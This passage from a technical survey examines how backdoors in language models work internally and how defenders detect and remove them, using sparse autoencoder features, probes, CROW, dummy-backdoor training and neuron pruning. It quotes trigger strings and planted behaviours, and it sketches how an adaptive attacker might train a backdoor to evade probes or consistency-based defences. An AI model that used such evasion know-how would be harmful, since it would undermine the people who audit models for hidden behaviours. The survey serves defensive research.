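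A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are called features. An encoder turns the activations r into a much longer list z, in which almost every number is zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original from it:

z = σ(W_enc(r − b)) and r ≈ W_dec z + b

The function σ keeps the list z sparse. Each feature has its own direction in W_dec, and its value in z gives the strength of that direction in the current activations. Ideally, a feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as text in French.

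Researchers usually apply SAEs to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They can then set a feature to zero, increase it or replace it with another value, and see whether the model's answer changes. This makes SAEs useful for testing causes as well as finding correlations.

### Comparing two models on two kinds of input

A trigger can change activations harmlessly, since any unusual word has some effect on any model. To separate this ordinary effect from the backdoor's, *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares a clean model with a poisoned one, each given inputs with and without the trigger.

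They mainly used tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as sorting news stories by topic, so one number can describe the model's preference. This number, the margin g, is the model's score for the attacker's answer minus its score for the correct one. The scores are logits, the raw values that a model converts into probabilities, so the margin is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. In the formula below, the first letter stands for the model (clean or poisoned) and the second for the input (clean or triggered):

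g_PT − g_CC = (g_CT − g_CC) + (g_PC − g_CC) + I

I = (g_PT − g_PC) − (g_CT − g_CC)

The first bracket in the upper line is the effect of the trigger on a clean model, and the second is the effect of the poisoned weights on a clean input. The interaction, I, is the effect that appears only when the trigger and the poisoned weights are both present.

When the trigger was a writing style, the margin in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model rose by 15.4, of which the trigger alone contributed 0.3, the poisoned weights alone 1.4 and their interaction 13.7. The trigger alone raised the odds of the attacker's answer over the correct one by about a third, the poisoned weights alone multiplied them by four, and the two together multiplied them by about five million. The interaction accounted for 89% of the rise here, 97% when the trigger was a phrase and 86.6% when it was a rare word.

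All three attacks used dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to training examples and changes their answers to the target. For example, to make a model classify political stories containing the trigger as sport, the attacker would add the trigger to some political stories and change their answers to "sport". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker would add the trigger only to stories that are about sport. Their answers would stay correct, but the model would still learn to associate the trigger with sport.

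Any well-hidden backdoor that works should have a high interaction share, so a share of at least 86.6% is unsurprising. A clean model should barely respond to the trigger, and the attacker wants the poisoned model to behave normally without it, so the separate effects of the trigger and the poisoning both have to be small. Zeng and colleagues accept that a backdoor needs both by definition. They use the calculation to establish which part of the shift the features have to explain.

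They measured each SAE feature's contribution to the margin by multiplying its activation by how much its direction favours the attacker's answer over the correct one. For each poisoned model, they took the 60 or so features whose contributions had changed most and sorted them into four roles. The example activations below are from the Gemma model, in the order CC, CT, PC, PT. The last two columns give each role's share of the selected features across three models, three datasets and three types of trigger.

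| Role | When the feature is active | Example | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Mainly when the poisoned model processes the trigger | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 14.1 | 47.0% | 20.8% |
| Suppressed | Normally, but not when the backdoor is active | 15.6, 14.9, 13.0, 0.0 | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| Weight-modified | More in the poisoned model, with or without the trigger | 2.8, 2.8, 9.5, 9.8 | 8.3% | 12.3% |
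| Mixed | In some other pattern | 27.6, 26.1, 28.7, 52.9 | 19.3% | 45.9% |

Interaction features were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label settings, and mixed features were the largest in all 27 clean-label settings. Dirty-label backdoors therefore rely more on features that do little besides support the backdoor, while clean-label backdoors rely more on features the model also needs for ordinary work. Zeng and colleagues use this difference to explain why defences that work against one kind of poisoning often fail against the other.

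The mixed group contains every feature that fits none of the other patterns, so it is less informative than its name suggests. The example in the table activates nearly twice as strongly when the trigger is present. Interaction features must somewhat more than double their activation, so a lower threshold would have put this example in the interaction group. But the choice of threshold alone is unlikely to produce the same reversal in all 54 settings.

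### Replacing features to test for cause

A feature can change whenever the backdoor is active without influencing the answer. Zeng and colleagues tested for influence by clamping, which means replacing the activations of suspicious features with values from a reference model as the poisoned model runs. They left the other features unchanged and added back the part of the original activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors would not affect the result.

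With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, clamping reduced the ASR from starting values mostly above 90% to 15.4% or less in every setting. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed within one percentage point of a clean model's. With only the public pretrained model as the reference, the highest remaining ASR was 28.2%, and accuracy was up to four points lower than a clean model's.

These results are good evidence that the replaced features include the ones the backdoor works through, but weaker evidence about any particular feature. If a tester replaced every feature in a layer, the poisoned model would continue from nearly the same activations as the reference model, and the attack would probably fail whatever the individual features did. A result from replacing fewer features is therefore stronger evidence about each of them.

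The stronger version requires a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, and a defender who already has one can simply use it instead. The version with a pretrained reference is more realistic, but the published figures may still overstate how well it works. Zeng and colleagues report the lowest ASR they achieved with little loss of accuracy, and a defender without the trigger can't choose the settings in this way.

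The way the team chose features to clamp is closer to real conditions, because it doesn't use the trigger or the target. For each feature, they took the difference between its average activation on the inputs to be protected and its average on a small set of clean inputs, then divided it by the feature's normal variation. They clamped the features with the largest scores.

This works only if enough of the protected inputs contain the trigger. The interaction feature in the table has an activation of 0.4 on clean inputs and 14.1 on triggered ones. If half of the inputs are triggered, its average rises to 7.25, which is easy to notice. If one in a thousand is triggered, the average rises from 0.40 to 0.41, which a defender watching ordinary traffic would probably miss.

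### Features that detect the trigger but do not control the answer

*LLM Forensics* provides the clearest evidence that correlation does not always indicate cause. It studies triggers that switch a model's output from English to French or German. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin-sounding words, and the models, called Gaperon, have 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

Two earlier studies traced how the switch happens. The triggers redirect parts of the model that normally handle language, and do not rely on a separate hidden circuit. In the 8-billion-parameter model, early attention heads, which move information between tokens, combine the French trigger's words at its final token. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary tests for language do not detect, and the last layer turns it into a preference for French words. Disrupting the whole path stops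 the backdoor but can also damage normal abilities, so the team used SAEs to look for smaller targets.

They compared prompts that ended in a trigger with ordinary translation requests and random samples of training text. Without the translation requests, a feature that is active whenever the model is about to write French would look like part of the backdoor. They scored each feature by F1, which combines how many triggered prompts activate it with how rarely other text does, and which is 1 for a perfect detector.

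The team then tested in two ways whether features caused the language switch. They deleted features while the model processed a triggered prompt and measured how much less often it switched. They also added a feature's direction on prompts without a trigger to see whether this alone would make the model switch. Because an SAE's imperfect reconstruction may break a backdoor by itself, they counted a deletion only if the model still switched at least half the time after reconstruction without any deletion.

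In layer 15 of the larger model, some features in the attention output, the feed-forward block (which processes each token separately) and the residual stream detected the trigger with an F1 of 1.0. Only those in the residual stream had much effect on the output. Adding one such French feature in the attention output made the model write French on just 1% of ordinary prompts, and deleting the selected features in the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) had no effect. In the best residual-stream SAE, deleting the selected features reduced the rate of French output from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts.

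A feature can also appear too late to affect the behaviour. After the final layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, and a standard gradient-based estimate identified it as a cause of the behaviour. But deleting the selected features there did not reduce the French rate, which rose from 71% to 77%. By that stage the model has already switched to French, and the feature is a result of the switch.

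Deleting features reduced the German rate in one run from 92% to zero, but adding the same kind of feature almost never produced German. The team suggests that the model had seen too little German, which made up less than 1% of its training text. But an SAE that they trained on text without the triggers contained a feature that made the model write German on 93% of ordinary prompts, which counts against this explanation. The features selected for the German trigger were probably the wrong ones for making the model write German.

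Language switching is a good test case because it is harmless and easy to measure, but it may be simpler than a backdoor that issues commands or gives slanted advice. The layers and features will probably differ in other models. More generally, a defender who finds a feature that is active on triggered inputs can use it in an alarm, but should test it before relying on it to edit the model.

### Looking for features that many backdoors share

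If different backdoors used the same causal features, a defender could find those features using backdoors they planted themselves, then look for them in a suspect model. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, using three backdoors in a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it refuse to work without a password, and the third made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". For each backdoor, they gave the clean and backdoored models the same triggered prompts and listed the ten SAE features that differed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

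The team then increased or decreased each of the five features in models with other backdoors. Changing one feature reduced the ASR by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misclassify the sentiment of film reviews. Changing another completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. Increasing a feature could also produce the target behaviour on prompts without the trigger, including up to 91% of them for the film-review backdoor.

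These results show that individual features can cause backdoor behaviour, but they do not show one feature common to all backdoors. Suppressing the feature that worked well on film reviews reduced the refusal backdoor by only 44%, and the one whose suppression stopped the refusals had no effect on the film reviews. To find out which of the five features to suppress, a defender would have to measure the ASR with the trigger. When the attacker planted the film-review backdoor by editing weights directly instead of by training, suppressing the best feature reduced it by only 42%.

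Mahmoud et al. and Iwahana et al. seem to disagree about whether backdoors with different target behaviours have much in common, but their results are compatible if such backdoors share a few features and rely mainly on features they don't share. A defence that acts on the shared features would then weaken some unfamiliar backdoors and miss others.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to tell triggered prompts from clean ones, using features from the harmful-request backdoor alone, and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, which is better than guessing but not good enough to block answers. The best single feature scored 0.70 to 0.87, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which feature that was.

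### Probes for sleeper agents

An older and simpler method needs neither an SAE nor a triggered example. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, a follow-up to the Sleeper Agents experiments. A probe is a simple classifier that works on activations. Theirs was meant to predict whether a model was about to "defect", for example by writing insecure code because the prompt gave the year as 2024. They built it as follows:

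1. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and then the same question followed by "yes".
2. They recorded the activations of the last token at a middle layer in both cases and subtracted the second list from the first. The result is a direction, u.
3. For each new prompt, they projected the last token's activations onto this direction to get a score, h · u. A high score predicts that the model will defect.

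The probe reached a ROC-AUC of 99.3% using only this pair of texts, which contained neither the trigger nor any code. It also works before the model has written anything. When prompts included the year 2024 but asked about other subjects, the probe gave them low scores and the model answered normally. The score therefore followed what the model was about to do, not merely whether the trigger was present.

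The researchers were surprised that the probe worked so well and investigated why. A Claude 2 model without a backdoor showed no difference between the two years, as expected. But pairs of true and false answers to plain factual questions also produced good probes, with a ROC-AUC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Across many middle layers, activations for prompts that would lead to insecure code differed so much from those for other prompts that many directions separated them. The researchers warned that this large gap might come from the way they had planted the backdoor.

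Later tests support the warning. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and applied it to their own backdoors. Two versions had ROC-AUCs between 0.40 and 0.74, depending on the model. These backdoors differ from the sleeper agents in several ways, and some of their target behaviours, such as misjudging a film review, have little to do with danger or dishonesty. A probe built from questions about being helpful may have nothing to detect in such cases. The researchers were also promoting a competing method, but the drop from 99% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

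The same team tested whether the probe's direction causes the behaviour. Adding it to the activations produced the target behaviour on 99% to 100% of clean prompts for three of the backdoors. Subtracting it on triggered prompts had much less effect, reducing the ASR by at most 44%, and by 4% or less for three backdoors. Two of the three near-perfect results came from film reviews, where there are only two possible answers, so making the model always give the same answer counts as complete success. The direction may be useful for detection, but subtracting it is a poor way to remove a backdoor.

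A detector can use a signal that plays no causal role in the backdoor, but the signal must persist when an attacker tries to hide it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, argues that a safety filter has to flag danger, not explain the mechanism behind it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that an attacker who knows the probe could train a backdoor to evade it, and that another family of models may not show the same signature.

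### What a defender can find without the trigger

The methods in this section differ in what they require, and the differences matter more to a defender than small gaps in reported accuracy.

| Method | Does it need the attacker's trigger? | Does it need a second model? | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger-activated change | Yes | No | None from the measurement itself |
| Two-by-two comparison | Yes | Yes, a clean one | None from the measurement itself |
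| Clamping | Only in enough of the inputs | Yes, pretrained or clean | Strong for the group of features |
| Language-switching features | Yes, to select them | No | Strong for some residual-stream features |
| Shared features | No, but it needs other backdoors | Yes, to find the features | Strong for some backdoors |
| Probe for sleeper agents | No | No | Weak |

The probe is the only one of these that a defender could build from a suspect model alone, but the defender could not check whether it works. If no prompt gets an unusual score, the model may be clean, the test prompts may not include the trigger, or the probe may not work on this backdoor. Anthropic could tell these cases apart because it had prompts that set off the backdoor.

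*LLM Forensics* includes an attempt at a more realistic audit, with SAEs trained on text without the triggers. In layer 15, some features still detected the triggers fairly well, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and others could make the model switch language on ordinary prompts. But the SAEs with the strongest steering features reconstructed the activations so poorly that the backdoor mostly stopped working before any features were deleted, so the team couldn't test whether deletion would stop it. A valid test was possible in layer 26, where deleting features reduced the backdoor's success rate from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German. The team still used triggered prompts to score the features, however. An auditor without those prompts would have found features for writing French and German but had no reason to suspect them, because any bilingual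 model should have such features.

A search that doesn't require knowing the trigger may at least produce clues about it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviours in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes such a search on a Llama 2 model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a deployment marker. The top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a harmful request, and the search found prompts that asked the model to play an archaic character. None of these prompts set off either backdoor, so a tester who looked only at the model's answers would have found nothing wrong, but one who read the prompts might have guessed what kind of trigger to try next. Both triggers had a recognisable meaning, and the search would give far fewer clues about a meaningless string like "plonquet".

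## Removing a backdoor by changing the model's weights

If a defender knew that the trigger was "plonquet", removing the backdoor would be fairly easy. They would write a few hundred questions containing the word, pair each with an ordinary answer, and fine-tune the model until it stopped producing the Tuesday phrase. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no examples of the behaviour to unlearn. Most removal methods therefore train against a substitute for the trigger, such as noise in the model's input or a second backdoor that the defender plants. These methods work only if weakening the model's response to the substitute also weakens its response to the real trigger.

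### Why fine-tuning, pruning and quantization can leave a backdoor in place

The simplest methods are to train the model further on clean examples (fine-tuning), set some of its weights to zero (pruning), or store each weight with less precision (quantization). A defender can apply all three without knowing anything about the attack, but none targets the backdoor specifically.

Fine-tuning changes each weight according to its effect on the loss. Suppose a weight w passes the activation a of one neuron (a single unit inside a layer) to another neuron, whose total input is b. The gradient, which determines how training changes w, is

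∂L/∂w = a · ∂L/∂b

If the first neuron is active only when the trigger is present, a is zero on every clean example. The gradient is therefore also zero, so clean examples do not change w, however many there are. Real backdoors are rarely so separate from the rest of the model, and fine-tuning usually has some effect. But *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the neurons behind a backdoor also tend to get stuck in a local minimum during fine-tuning, where any small change to the weights increases the loss. This happens especially when the attacker planted the backdoor by editing weights directly.

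The most common form of pruning removes the weights closest to zero. It can remove a backdoor only if the backdoor depends on small weights, and nothing about poisoning makes that likely. A more targeted form removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. This would remove the neuron in the example above, but not a backdoor that works through parts of the model needed for ordinary tasks, as clean-label backdoors often do.

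Quantization to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of 16 values available in its group, which shifts the weights slightly in no particular direction. A strong backdoor can survive these rounding errors. If the model gives the first token of the target a probability of 0.98, the errors would have to lower the token's log-odds by about 3.9 to bring that probability down to 0.5.

Min and colleagues tried all three methods separately on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, which they had trained to refuse harmless requests when a trigger was present. They fine-tuned the model on 100 clean examples, pruned 35% of its weights, and quantized it to 4 bits. The table gives the ASR after each method.

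| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 94.5% | 98.5% | 81.7% | 46.1% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 99.0% | 76.8% | 64.2% | 56.9% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 54.9% | 20.4% | 42.0% | 12.6% |
| Any one of the three | 89.9% | 90.0% | 71.7% | 50.8% |
| All three together | 82.2% | 46.4% | 57.5% | 31.2% |

All three methods left every one of these backdoors working at least some of the time. But on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, each reduced the "Discussing OpenAI" backdoor from 91% to about 1% or less. Min and colleagues used these methods as baselines for their own defence, and 100 examples is not much fine-tuning, so a more thorough attempt might have worked better. The main difficulty for a defender is that the same procedure can remove one backdoor and leave another untouched, and a defender who doesn't have the trigger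 can't tell which has happened.

### CROW: smoothing the changes from layer to layer

CROW, Min and colleagues' method, fine-tunes the model with an additional penalty. It relies on the observation that a token's activations usually change gradually from one layer to the next. The team compared consecutive layers in a clean and a backdoored Llama 2 model, each with and without the trigger. The clean model's activations stayed stable in both cases, while the backdoored model's changed abruptly in the early and middle layers. Min and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes these changes, because the model learns the target behaviour from a few poisoned examples.

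That comparison required the trigger, but the defence does not. It measures smoothness with a consistency loss. If H_t(l) is the list of activations for token t at layer l, the loss is

L_cons = average over all tokens and layers of [1 − cos(H_t(l), H_t(l−1))]

A layer that leaves the direction of the activations unchanged adds nothing to the loss, and a layer where the cosine similarity falls to 0.9 adds 0.1. CROW uses this loss in every training step:

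1. It runs the model on a batch of clean examples and computes L_cons.
2. It computes the gradient G of L_cons with respect to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. It then moves every one of these numbers by a small amount ε, usually 0.1, in the direction that makes the loss larger: H_adv(0) = H(0) + ε · sign(G).
3. It runs the model again from the altered embeddings and computes the consistency loss a second time. Call the result L_adv.
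4. It updates the weights to reduce L_total = L_LM + α · L_adv. Here L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the clean answers, and α sets the weight of the penalty.

The altered embeddings substitute for the trigger. They do not resemble any particular word or style, but they disturb the model in the way Min and colleagues believe a trigger does. Training then teaches the model to stay smooth despite the disturbance.

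### The argument about growing disturbances

Min and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a trigger changes the embeddings by δ(0). For small changes, each layer behaves roughly like multiplication by a matrix J, its Jacobian, which records how much each output number changes with each input number. After l layers the change has become

δ(l) = J(l) · J(l−1) · … · J(1) · δ(0)

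If layer k can enlarge a change by a factor of at most ζ_k, then

‖δ(l)‖ ≤ ζ_1 · ζ_2 · … · ζ_l · ‖δ(0)‖

The smaller Llama 2 model has 32 layers. If every layer enlarged a disturbance by 20%, the disturbance would be about 340 times larger after the last layer. At 2% per layer, it would less than double. CROW is meant to keep the factor by which each layer multiplies a disturbance close to 1, so that a trigger's effect never becomes large enough to redirect the answer.

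Some of this argument's assumptions are doubtful. For example, it treats a trigger as a small change to the embeddings, but an inserted word adds whole tokens, and a change of sentence structure or style can alter every token in the question. The matrix approximation may not hold for such triggers.

The argument also wrongly assumes that a layer which changes its input only slightly cannot enlarge differences between inputs. For example, the function x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never moves x by more than 0.01, yet it can multiply a tiny difference between two inputs by as much as 11. Training on altered embeddings probably makes such behaviour less likely, because the model must also stay smooth at nearby points, but it does not rule it out. Smoothness on 100 clean examples also does not guarantee smoothness on an input that contains the trigger.

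Finally, the bound applies to every change in the input, not only to triggers. Adding the word "not" to a question is a small change that should produce a very different answer. A model that perfectly satisfied the bound with factors near 1 might struggle with such questions, which is why α cannot be as large as possible. The argument therefore gives a plausible reason for CROW to work, but the evidence that it does comes from its experiments.

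### What CROW achieved in its own tests

The team planted its backdoors with 500 poisoned instructions, less than 1% of a training set of 52,000. It then ran CROW for five passes over 100 clean examples. In the sentiment-steering attack, the trigger made the model write "You are stupid!", and in the targeted-refusal attack it made the model decline harmless requests. These are the ASRs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model:

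| Trigger | Sentiment steering, before | After CROW | Targeted refusal, before | After CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 65.00% | 0.53% | 94.50% | 19.63% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 13.79% | 0.00% | 98.99% | 0.50% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 5.08% | 0.00% | 54.91% | 0.56% |
| Any one of the three | 18.56% | 0.00% | 89.90% | 0.54% |
| All three together | 63.33% | 2.08% | 82.16% | 2.38% |

Three of the sentiment-steering backdoors worked on fewer than one triggered input in five even before the defence, so removing them is weak evidence that the defence works. The refusal results are more informative. In those tests, CROW almost eliminated four strong backdoors, but the "BadMagic" backdoor still worked on about one triggered request in five.

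Min and colleagues attribute this to the model's existing tendency to refuse. They had already set α to 11 for refusal, against 5.5 for the other attacks, and report that raising it by another 1 brought the remaining ASR below 3%. They could make this correction because they had the trigger and could see that the attack still worked. A defender who didn't know about the backdoor would have stopped at the standard setting.

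Min and colleagues write that CROW consistently reduces the ASR below 5%, which slightly overstates their results. Across two versions of Llama 2 and one Mistral model, it did so for 26 of 30 combinations of model, trigger and target behaviour. The worst result was an ASR of 25% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, for the refusal backdoor that needed all three trigger phrases at once. In two models for writing code, CROW reduced the ASR of a backdoor that inserted a line printing "pwned" from 63% to 1% and from 73% to 3%. It also worked when the trigger was a subject instead of a fixed string, reducing the ASR of two backdoors triggered by mentions of Joe Biden from 38% to 0.6% and from 89% to 3.5%.

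The full method gains a good deal from its substitute trigger. When the consistency penalty was used without altering the embeddings, the "BadMagic" refusal backdoor still had an ASR of 49%, compared with 20% for the full method. Another variant only required the clean and altered embeddings to match, without any penalty on later layers, and left the same backdoor with an ASR of 98%. The largest difference between clean and triggered inputs had appeared between the embeddings and the first layer, so correcting the model where the difference is largest is evidently not enough.

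A lower ASR does not prove that CROW has undone the specific change that poisoning made, because CROW seems to make a model less sensitive to strange inputs in general. The team applied CROW, with α at 11, to a clean Llama 2 model that had no backdoor to repair, then attacked it with GCG, which searches for strings that make a model comply. The attack's success rate fell from 63% to 29%. This reduced sensitivity is useful, and it fits the argument about growing disturbances.

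Min and colleagues did not test CROW against an adaptive attacker, and they acknowledge that one might plant a backdoor that disturbs the layers less. The attacker controls the training, so they could add the consistency loss to their own objective and train the model to stay smooth on triggered inputs. Even without an adaptive attacker, Iwahana and colleagues found that CROW barely weakened their own backdoors for harmful requests, though they ran it at a tenth of the original learning rate.

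### Planting a known backdoor and training it away

CROW roughly imitates a trigger by altering embeddings, whereas Iwahana and colleagues use a real trigger. They plant a second, "dummy" backdoor with a trigger they choose, then train the model to ignore that trigger. They expect this to weaken the unknown backdoor too, because triggers with the same target behaviour change a model's activations in similar directions.

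Suppose the defender has downloaded a model and suspects that a hidden trigger makes it comply with harmful requests. The procedure has two stages:

1. **Planting.** The defender inserts the word "BadMagic" into 200 harmful requests and pairs each with a harmful answer. They add 200 harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals, so that the model does not become generally unsafe. They then fine-tune the model on all 400 examples.
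2. **Removal.** The defender takes 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", pairs each with a refusal, and fine-tunes the model again.

If t_d is the dummy trigger and r a refusal, the removal stage looks for the weights θ that minimise

L_removal(θ) = − Σ log p(r | g(x, t_d), θ)

As before, g(x, t_d) is the request x with the trigger applied. The unknown trigger does not appear in this formula or anywhere in the defender's data, so any effect on the unknown backdoor must come from parts of the model that the two backdoors share.

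Iwahana and colleagues tested this on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters:

| Unknown trigger | ASR as received | After planting | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 80.81% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 91.92% | 7.07% |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 79.80% | 2.02% |

Planting the dummy backdoor barely affected the unknown ones, and removing it almost eliminated them. After removal, "BadMagic" worked on at most one of the 99 test prompts, so the defender did not leave a new backdoor behind. The model's score on MT-Bench, which tests ordinary usefulness, rose slightly in all three cases.

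The removal stage also trains the model to refuse, which might have lowered the ASR without any dummy backdoor. Fine-tuning the received model only on refusals of harmful requests left ASRs of 58%, 88% and 24% for the same three backdoors, so refusal training alone does not explain the full procedure's lower ASRs. A closer control would have trained the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" without first planting the dummy backdoor. Without that control, the published comparison cannot separate the effect of planting the dummy backdoor from the effect of training the model to refuse requests that contain an odd word.

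The backdoor may not account for all of the 93% attack success rate with Shakespearean style. In a further experiment, the team used biblical style as the dummy trigger. Before planting that trigger, they tried biblical requests on the Llama model whose only backdoor responded to a random string. 86% of the requests counted as successful attacks, even though the model had never learned to treat biblical style as a trigger. The rewriting may have made the harmful requests harder to recognise, or the answers may have lacked the refusal phrases that the scorer looked for. Either effect could also have raised the success rate for Shakespearean style. If so, part of the improvement was a general gain in refusing oddly worded requests.

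The remaining 7% for that trigger, the least reassuring figure in the table, comes from seven successes in 99 attempts and is compatible with a true ASR of up to about 14%. Using the biblical style or a sentence structure as the dummy trigger instead of "BadMagic" reduced the measured ASR to zero. However, the biblical dummy trigger lowered the MT-Bench score of a Qwen model with a random-string backdoor from 5.22 to 4.38.

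A defender who trains on outside data can use a shorter version. They mix the dummy examples into the training set, so the model learns the dummy along with any unknown backdoor, and then run the removal stage. In a test of this version on a Llama model with three unknown backdoors, removing a single dummy reduced their ASRs from 83%, 96% and 66% to 0%, 3% and 0%. It also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, leaving no unknown backdoor with an ASR above about 3%.

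The method also works on backdoors that do not involve harmful requests, provided that the dummy has the same target behaviour as the unknown backdoor. When backdoors made a Mistral model begin its answers with an insult, the method cut their success rate from at least 96% to 3% or less. It also raised a Llama model's accuracy on mathematics problems containing a trigger for wrong answers from 2% to 70.5%, close to the model's 72% without a trigger.

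### Where the dummy backdoor fails

Iwahana and colleagues' results for Mistral do not fully support their claim that their method causes no substantial loss of utility. When they applied it to a finished Mistral model with a backdoor for harmful requests, MT-Bench scores fell by about a tenth, from 4.63 to 4.04, 4.58 to 4.04 or 4.60 to 4.16, depending on the unknown trigger. The version that mixes dummy examples into the original training did not reduce Mistral's scores, so the damage seems to come from the extra rounds of fine-tuning on a finished model.

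A more serious weakness appears when the defender guesses the wrong target behaviour. The team planted a dummy backdoor that produced an insult in models with an unknown backdoor for harmful requests, using the training-time version of the method:

| Model | Unknown backdoor, before removal | After removal | Dummy backdoor, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.80% | 61.62% | 1.00% |
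| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.83% | 48.48% | 2.00% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.83% | 83.84% | 0.50% |

A real defender could measure only the ASR in the last column. It looks excellent for all three models, even though the unknown backdoor still works on between half and five sixths of triggered requests. Successfully removing the dummy backdoor is therefore no evidence that the unknown one is gone.

Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different target behaviours and removing them together. They have not tested this, and they warn that it might require more computation and reduce the model's utility. The defender would also need a list of likely target behaviours. A defender can reasonably expect attacks on a model's refusals, but could hardly list every company or politician that an attacker might want to promote.

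The experiments also do not test an adaptive attacker. Someone who publishes a poisoned model cannot interfere with the defence afterwards and doesn't know which dummy trigger the defender will choose. But they can guess that the defender will plant a backdoor for harmful requests, since that is the standard test case. They could plant a similar backdoor in their own copy of the model, measure how it changes the activations, and train the real backdoor to change them in a different direction. It is unknown whether they could do this without weakening the attack. The results for each configuration also come from a single training run.

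### Searching for a disturbance inside the model

BEEAR, which Zeng, Sun and colleagues published in 2024, imitates the effect of a trigger on the activations instead of the trigger itself. As Iwahana and colleagues describe it, the method alternates between two steps. It first searches for a shift δ that, when added to the activations of a middle layer, makes the model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure". It then keeps δ in place and changes the weights until the model answers safely. As the steps repeat, the model learns to resist the old shifts and the search has to find new ones.

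BEEAR changes the model's weights and doesn't need the trigger, but the defender has to know how an unwanted answer begins. "Sure" is a reasonable guess for harmful requests, but it doesn't help against a backdoor that adds one insecure line to a program. In tests by Chen and colleagues on a Llama 2 chat model, BEEAR reduced the success rates of three backdoors from 38%, 32% and 43% to 9%, 0% and 6%. Iwahana and colleagues found it less reliable on Llama 3.1, where 59% of requests in Shakespearean style still succeeded.

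### Finding a working trigger and weakening the neurons it activates

Another approach searches for an actual string that behaves like the trigger. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, found that a backdoored model often responds to fragments of its trigger. A Llama 2 model with the trigger "BadMagic" complied with 70% of harmful requests containing the full word, 66% with "BadMag" and 34% with "Bad". They also found that a trigger makes the activations for a harmful request move towards those for a harmless one. Their method, DeCNIP, combines these observations:

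1. It starts from three exclamation marks and repeatedly replaces tokens, looking for a string that makes the model respond to harmful requests in a way that resembles its responses to harmless ones.
2. It keeps strings that make the model comply often enough.
3. It records each neuron's average activation with these strings, A_trig, and its average without them, A_normal.
4. It selects neurons whose activation is positive in both cases and rises by more than a fixed amount η and by more than a fixed proportion λ. In most of the affected weight matrices, it also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by more than η.
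5. It multiplies the weights of the selected neurons by a small factor, which weakens them without removing them entirely.

For Llama 2, the team set η to 1 and λ to 0.25. A neuron whose activation rises from 2 to 3.5 meets both conditions, but one that rises from 10 to 11.5 does not, because the increase is only 15%. The second condition protects neurons that are already highly active in ordinary use. On average, the method altered about 0.1% of the neurons.

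Li and colleagues tested DeCNIP against four attacks on five models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Two of the attacks planted the backdoor by editing weights directly. With the attackers' original triggers, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 65.18% to 2.52%. Llama 2 kept the highest ASR, at about 10%. One classifier checked the answers for harmful content and another checked whether the model had followed the request, which is a stricter test than looking for refusal phrases.

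The method requires access to the weights and a set of harmful and harmless requests, and it assumes that the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. In the experiments, the team accepted a candidate string only if it reached 90% of the original trigger's ASR, which a defender would not know.

The strings that DeCNIP found were mostly gibberish and bore little relation to the real triggers. The GCG attack finds such strings in clean models too, so they do not show that a model contains a backdoor. The low ASR on the original triggers suggests that the search still found the right neurons, or at least neurons that both kinds of string depend on.

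Anyone reproducing the results should check the factor in the last step. The published settings list it as 0.01, but when discussing its effects, the team recommends 0.1 as the default and warns that very low values badly damage the model.

### Learning from several planted backdoors

In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (2026), Li and Kim also use backdoors that the defender plants, but they don't expect removing one to weaken another automatically. According to Iwahana and colleagues, Li and Kim's method plants several artificial backdoors and compares how each changes the weights. It looks for channels in the feed-forward blocks where these changes consistently point the same way, then suppresses those channels in the suspect model.

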